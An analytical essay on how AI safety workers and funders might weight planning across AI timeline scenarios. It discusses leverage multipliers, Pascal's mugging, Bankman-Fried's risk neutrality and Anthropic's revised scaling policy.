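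*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is a reply that accepts the log-odds goal but calls the talk of dying demotivating. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player plays as though one of them will come. Unlike a card player, who knows what is in the deck, people working on AI don't know all the ways things might turn out well, and pursuing one could ruin another they haven't noticed.

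In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer argues that if the odds of survival really are that low, appealing to a wonderful future is as Pascalian as the mugger's offer. He doubts they are that low, because a person's best model of AI could be wrong, so their overall probability of survival can differ from the model's. Suppose the model implies a one-in-a-million chance of survival, but the person thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the odds of survival are even. The overall chance is then about 2.5 percent. Most of that chance comes from the model being wrong in some unknown way, which favours flexible preparation over a plan that assumes one particular error.

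### Levin's calculation

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin weights whole periods instead of single assumptions. Levin proposes that people plan around the dates when the most important decisions about AI will be made, then adjust for how much their own work matters at each date.

The example is a master's degree in public policy that takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes its holder 40 percent more effective in each later year. If transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, taking the degree would be exactly as good as starting work at the start of 2027. Starting work then gives seven years of ordinary effectiveness, and taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times that, which is also seven.

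A single date would leave out most of the uncertainty, so Levin uses a spread of dates from Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 25 percent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. But he expects many of the important decisions to come later, with 15 percent of their importance falling before 2029 and 40 percent after 2036.

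Levin then multiplies each share by a leverage figure and rescales the results so that they add to 100 percent.

| Period | Share of importance | Multiplier | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13.3 | 13% |

The multipliers reverse the advice about the degree. A student gives up everything they could have done before 2029 and gains 40 percent on their work from 2029 to 2036, after which Levin assumes the degree makes no difference. Without multipliers, the loss is 15 and the gain is 0.4 × 45, or 18, so the degree is slightly better. With them, the loss rises to 45 and the gain is still 18, so the degree is worse.

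On these figures, the advice changes once the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2, so Levin's multiplier of 3 could be more than double the true value without affecting the decision. But the degree's original advantage was small, and a planner who thought the early years had no special leverage would still choose the degree.

The multipliers have a weak basis, since Levin adapted them from the median answers to "a slightly different question" in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving (CG), the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Levin calls this crude, but thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as the arguments for lower ones.

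Levin doesn't tell everyone to drop their long-term plans, and isn't sure that the AI safety field's current division of effort is far from the one the weighting implies. Levin has also taken four years' leave from a master's course and will probably not go back. This is a sign of sincerity, but it also means that the calculation supports a decision Levin had already largely made.

### Do short timelines carry more leverage?

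Levin relies on two of Greenblatt's arguments for the higher multiplier. First, if AI comes soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each person's contribution is a larger share of the total. World leaders and governments will probably pay more attention if it takes longer. Second, planners can prepare better for the near future, because they know roughly which companies, technical methods and politicians will matter.

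The order of events gives another reason to start with short timelines. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety, and AI will arrive in either five or ten years, with equal probability. If AI has not arrived after five years, all of them will spend the next five preparing for the later date. To give both scenarios the same number of working years, they would have to spend all of the first five on the earlier date.

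But some work for the later date cannot wait. Forethought's examples include building an AI safety community in China and supporting politicians who are still in junior offices, both of which take many years to pay off. The note appeared in January 2026 as a reply to the common view that short timelines have the most leverage. Delaney credits it to William MacAskill and Mia Taylor in *What timelines to act on*.

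Its less familiar argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. For every scenario, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of clearing four further hurdles and multiplied the four together. They assumed that nearly all the value of the future depends on coming close to the best possible one.

| Chance of success, if there is no AI takeover | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
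|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

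Taylor's reasoning about power shows how such figures arise. If AI research is automated by 2027, Taylor gave China a 10 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage (a lead that would let one country dominate the rest), and a 50 percent chance that such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power. For the United States, the figures were 85 and 22 percent. The combined risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 percent, which leaves a 76 percent chance of avoiding that outcome. For automation by 2045, Taylor's estimate of the American risk is lower, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50 percent.

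MacAskill's estimates are about a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mostly because he thinks few people have values good enough to lead to a near-best future. Both still rank the 2035 scenario first, 29 percent above 2027 for Taylor and 54 percent above it for MacAskill, so their disagreement affects the comparison between scenarios less than it affects the estimates themselves. The comparison is still imprecise. The authors call several of the figures "illegible guesses", and Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which cuts the lead of 2035 over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent.

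Forethought thinks experienced researchers can plausibly meet the threshold set by these ratios. Cutting takeover risk by one point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, or by 1.54 points on MacAskill's.

Forethought deliberately left out how likely the scenarios are, and that can matter far more. Suppose a planner gives 5 percent to automation by the end of 2027 and 30 percent to the 2035 scenario. The 2027 scenario is one-sixth as likely, so the planner would need to achieve about eight to nine times as much risk reduction there.

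Forethought instead points funders towards scenarios closer to 2035. Funders need time to spend large sums well, and with more time they might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that work under human control.

It adds that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, which would make its resources 2.1 to 6 times larger after eight years. This need not contradict the argument that early work counts for more because few people are doing it, since the two points apply to different planners. If each doubling of total effort reduces risk by the same amount, one person's effect depends on their share of the total. A researcher whose output stays the same therefore loses influence as the field grows, while a funder whose investments grow as fast as the field keeps the same share and loses nothing by waiting.

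The type of work matters too. Some people try to improve the future assuming no AI takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. Their work is worth more when a takeover is less likely, and Forethought expects the risk to be lower if AI takes longer. Forethought is unsure whether the work gets easier with time, and tentatively recommends that these people plan for 2045.

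Delaney notes that people with identical forecasts should still specialise in different scenarios. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts have more reason to prepare for very short timelines, and high-school students for longer ones. So leverage weighting can't produce a single ranking for the whole field, and anyone who quotes a multiplier needs to say whose leverage it measures.

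### How large a multiplier has to be

Suppose a scenario has probability p and every other scenario has a leverage of 1. The scenario takes half the total weight when its leverage L satisfies

p × L = (1 − p) × 1, so L = (1 − p)/p

| Probability | Leverage needed for half the weight | Weight if the multiplier is 3 | Weight if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 50% | 77% |
| 10% | 9 | 25% | 53% |
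| 1% | 99 | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.3% | 1% |

With a multiplier of 3, a scenario needs a probability of at least 25 percent to get half the weight. In Levin's calculation, the period before 2029 has 15 percent of the importance, so to get half the weight it needs 85/15, or about 5.7, times the average leverage of the other periods. That average is about 0.69 because Levin marks down the years after 2036, so a multiplier of about 3.9 would be enough.

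This is far from Pascal's mugging. A mugger who offers a one-in-a-million chance needs leverage of 999,999 to take half the victim's attention. A probability floor wouldn't affect Levin's periods, since even the least important has a 15 percent share. Floors are also slow to exclude the chains of assumptions that worried Yudkowsky. A plan's odds become terrible well before it reaches a floor. If its assumptions are independent and each has a 20 percent chance of being true, it takes six to put the plan below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and 22 to put it below Monton's.

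Limiting value also changes little, because Forethought's measure already limits it by scoring the future between 0 and 1. Taylor gives the 2027 scenario 0.21, so no other scenario can be more than 4.8 times as valuable. With MacAskill's figure of 0.044, the limit is about 23 times. Levin's shares add up to 100 percent before the multipliers are applied, which also prevents any one period from having unlimited stakes, but Levin's method does not limit the multipliers.

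Hanson's leverage penalty has a larger effect. If a claim to three times the usual influence starts with a prior three times lower, the multiplier cancels out and the weights go back to 15, 25, 20 and 40 percent. Restoring the factor of 3 then requires evidence. The evidence doesn't have to be strong, but a feeling that the next few years are decisive isn't enough if people would feel the same way in more than one ordinary period out of three.

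A count of the people in the field would be better evidence. If a person's leverage depends on their share of the total effort, a multiplier of 3 means the field will be three times as large in the later period. That takes about five years at 25 percent annual growth and more than eleven at 10 percent. Levin compares the years before 2029 with 2029 to 2036, so neglect alone could justify a 3 if the field grows fast, but with slow growth much of the figure has to come from the argument that near-term work is easier to target.

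### Who sets the multipliers

The most relevant limit is scepticism towards self-reported leverage. Levin's multipliers come from a grant-maker's internal survey, but Levin doesn't give the survey question. Forethought's come from the judgement of two authors. These people know the field well, but they also work in it, and outsiders have little to check their numbers against.

The shrinkage formula pulls estimates towards a typical value, and does so more strongly the less reliable they are. If true leverage varies between periods about as much as the errors in people's estimates, with both measured as ratios, the formula halves the logarithm of each multiplier, so 3 becomes 1.7 and ⅓ becomes 0.58.

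| Period | No multipliers | Shrunken multipliers | Levin's multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 28% | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 27% | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 25% | 13% |

After shrinkage the four periods are nearly equal. The student should still skip the master's degree, since 1.7 is above the break-even of 1.2, but a funder dividing a budget would give the years after 2036 almost twice as much as it would under Levin's weights.

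The harm from a wrong multiplier depends on how planners use the weights. If a planner puts everything into the top-ranked scenario, a small change in one multiplier can move the whole budget. If instead every doubling of effort within a period does the same amount of good, the best plan divides the budget in proportion to the weights. In that case, if the true multipliers are all 1 and a funder follows Levin's, the mistake is as bad as losing about 26 percent of the budget, which is serious but not disastrous. The opposite mistake is about as bad.

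Spreading the budget doesn't remove the temptation to choose convenient numbers. In August 2026 Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, but said he couldn't rule it out within nine months. He told his interviewer, Wiblin, that such wide uncertainty doesn't entitle people to choose whichever timeline suits them. He wants governments to guard against an early arrival while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. The same warning applies to leverage, which is even harder to observe than a date. A planner who can't defend a 40 percent probability for a favourite scenario can usually find a leverage multiplier that gives the scenario the same weight.

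Others can partly check a planner's claim of leverage. Before 2029, the planner can write down which decisions they expect to influence and how. Others can later see whether those decisions took place and whether the planner was in a position to influence them. Such a record could reveal that a multiplier was based on access the planner never had, though it can't show how much a catastrophe's probability changed.

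### Double or nothing

Critics who accuse AI strategists of fanaticism often point to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading donor to effective altruism. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society, which means ranking gambles by expected value alone.

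Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a game, played repeatedly, with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of everything disappearing. Bankman-Fried wanted assurance that the two Earths wouldn't interact, since otherwise doubling them might not double the value. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

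| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop. The game works like the devil's trades in Beckstead and Thomas, in which every swap looks good but the whole series is ruinous. No single round involves a small probability, so applying a probability floor to each round separately would never give the player a reason to quit. A ceiling on value would give the player a reason to quit once another doubling was worth too little to justify the risk.

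In March 2024, at Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes the remark beside the exchange. Bankman-Fried's crime was using customers' money without permission, which risk-neutrality alone doesn't recommend, but the case showed that a person in charge of billions could be sincerely risk-neutral.

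Defenders can reply that Bankman-Fried would have staked everything on every round, while a researcher who prepares for 2028 leaves other people free to prepare for 2040. Suppose a donor makes 100 independent double-or-nothing bets, each with a 51 percent chance of winning and each staking 1 percent of their starting money. About 95 times in 100, they will end up with between 82 and 122 percent of that money. Similarly, a field with many separate projects can be risk-neutral about each of them without risking ruin.

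That protection fails if the projects all succeed or fail together. A field that moved entirely to the 2027 scenario because of one shared multiplier would be making a single bet, and so would a company whose own product is the danger.

### A company's case for staying in the race

The companies that build the most advanced AI also make claims about leverage. In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier version committed the company to reducing those risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

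Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the result could be a world that is "less safe". The least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that Anthropic has abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky, who doubted in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's work would make AI safer, advocated the changes. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments and now considers that approach a mistake.

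The difficulty with Anthropic's argument is that the company estimates its own D, the chance of making the difference. The argument does not rely on a tiny probability, so it is not Pascalian in that sense. The company's estimate is the good done by its safety research and example, minus the harm done by speeding up the race. Suppose the company estimates that its research and example lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that speeding up the race raises it by 0.9 points. The net benefit is 0.1 points, and an 11 percent overestimate of the good would erase it. A small error about either effect can therefore change the conclusion about whether the company should exist.

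Every company in the race could also make the same argument truthfully. If any one of them paused alone, it might make things worse, even though everyone would be safer if they all paused. The argument supports binding rules for all companies at least as well as it supports one company's decision to continue.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defends the change with reservations. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and values the transparency that the new risk reports and safety roadmap add. But it notes that these still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors respond.

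### The charge of fanaticism

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, makes the charge against people who think AI will bring catastrophe and want work on it to stop. He compares them to a stranger who claims to be a stranded alien and promises vast riches for $20. Cohen would tell the stranger that he is saving his money for a real alien and needs evidence, because a planet of people who believed such stories would give all its wealth to con artists. He considers the predictions of doom "rank speculation" and thinks it equally plausible to speculate that AI might bring utopia, or that safety research on real systems might postpone disaster for centuries.

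Cohen's demand for evidence is reasonable, but he applies it unevenly. He gives credit to researchers who build AI with an emphasis on safety because he thinks methods that work on today's problems will probably work on the largest ones. That is also a forecast, and Yudkowsky's main worry is that it is false. If two equally plausible stories lead to opposite conclusions, people have a reason to find out which is right, since nobody has shown that the two possibilities cancel out.

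Greenblatt replies that people don't call it Pascalian to fight in a war, or to campaign for a hard-to-pass policy that might make nuclear war less likely, although one person seldom decides either outcome. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that most people in AI safety are trying to reduce risks they put at 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and that the worry wouldn't apply even if the risk were a few orders of magnitude smaller. This is only a partial answer because, as Thornley argues, a high risk of disaster doesn't show that anybody can prevent it.

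Yudkowsky had addressed this problem. One more dollar or researcher always accounts for a tiny share of the total probability, he wrote, and that doesn't make a large project Pascalian. A project is Pascalian if its whole route to a good outcome has only a tiny chance of working and someone uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion. By this test, a researcher who expects to contribute one part in a million to an effort with a 10 percent chance of success is making a normal contribution. A plan that needs ten independent assumptions, each 20 percent likely, has about a 1 in 10 million chance of working, and it fails the test even if it requires only its author.

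The published weightings are clearly not Pascalian. Levin's smallest share is 15 percent and the largest multiplier is 3, and Forethought's values for the three scenarios differ by less than a factor of two. Neither conclusion depends on an astronomical future. The charge is more convincing against a planner who has lost hope in every likely scenario, as the log-odds table shows. If survival in the likely world has a one-in-a-million chance, acting on almost any hopeful story has a higher expected value, and the advantage grows as the planner's hope shrinks.

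Leverage weighting also remains fanatical in form, because neither Levin nor Forethought sets a maximum leverage ratio. A planner could set one in advance. If no scenario could count for more than ten times the others, a scenario with a probability below about 9 percent could not take half the weight, and Levin's student would still get the same advice about the degree.
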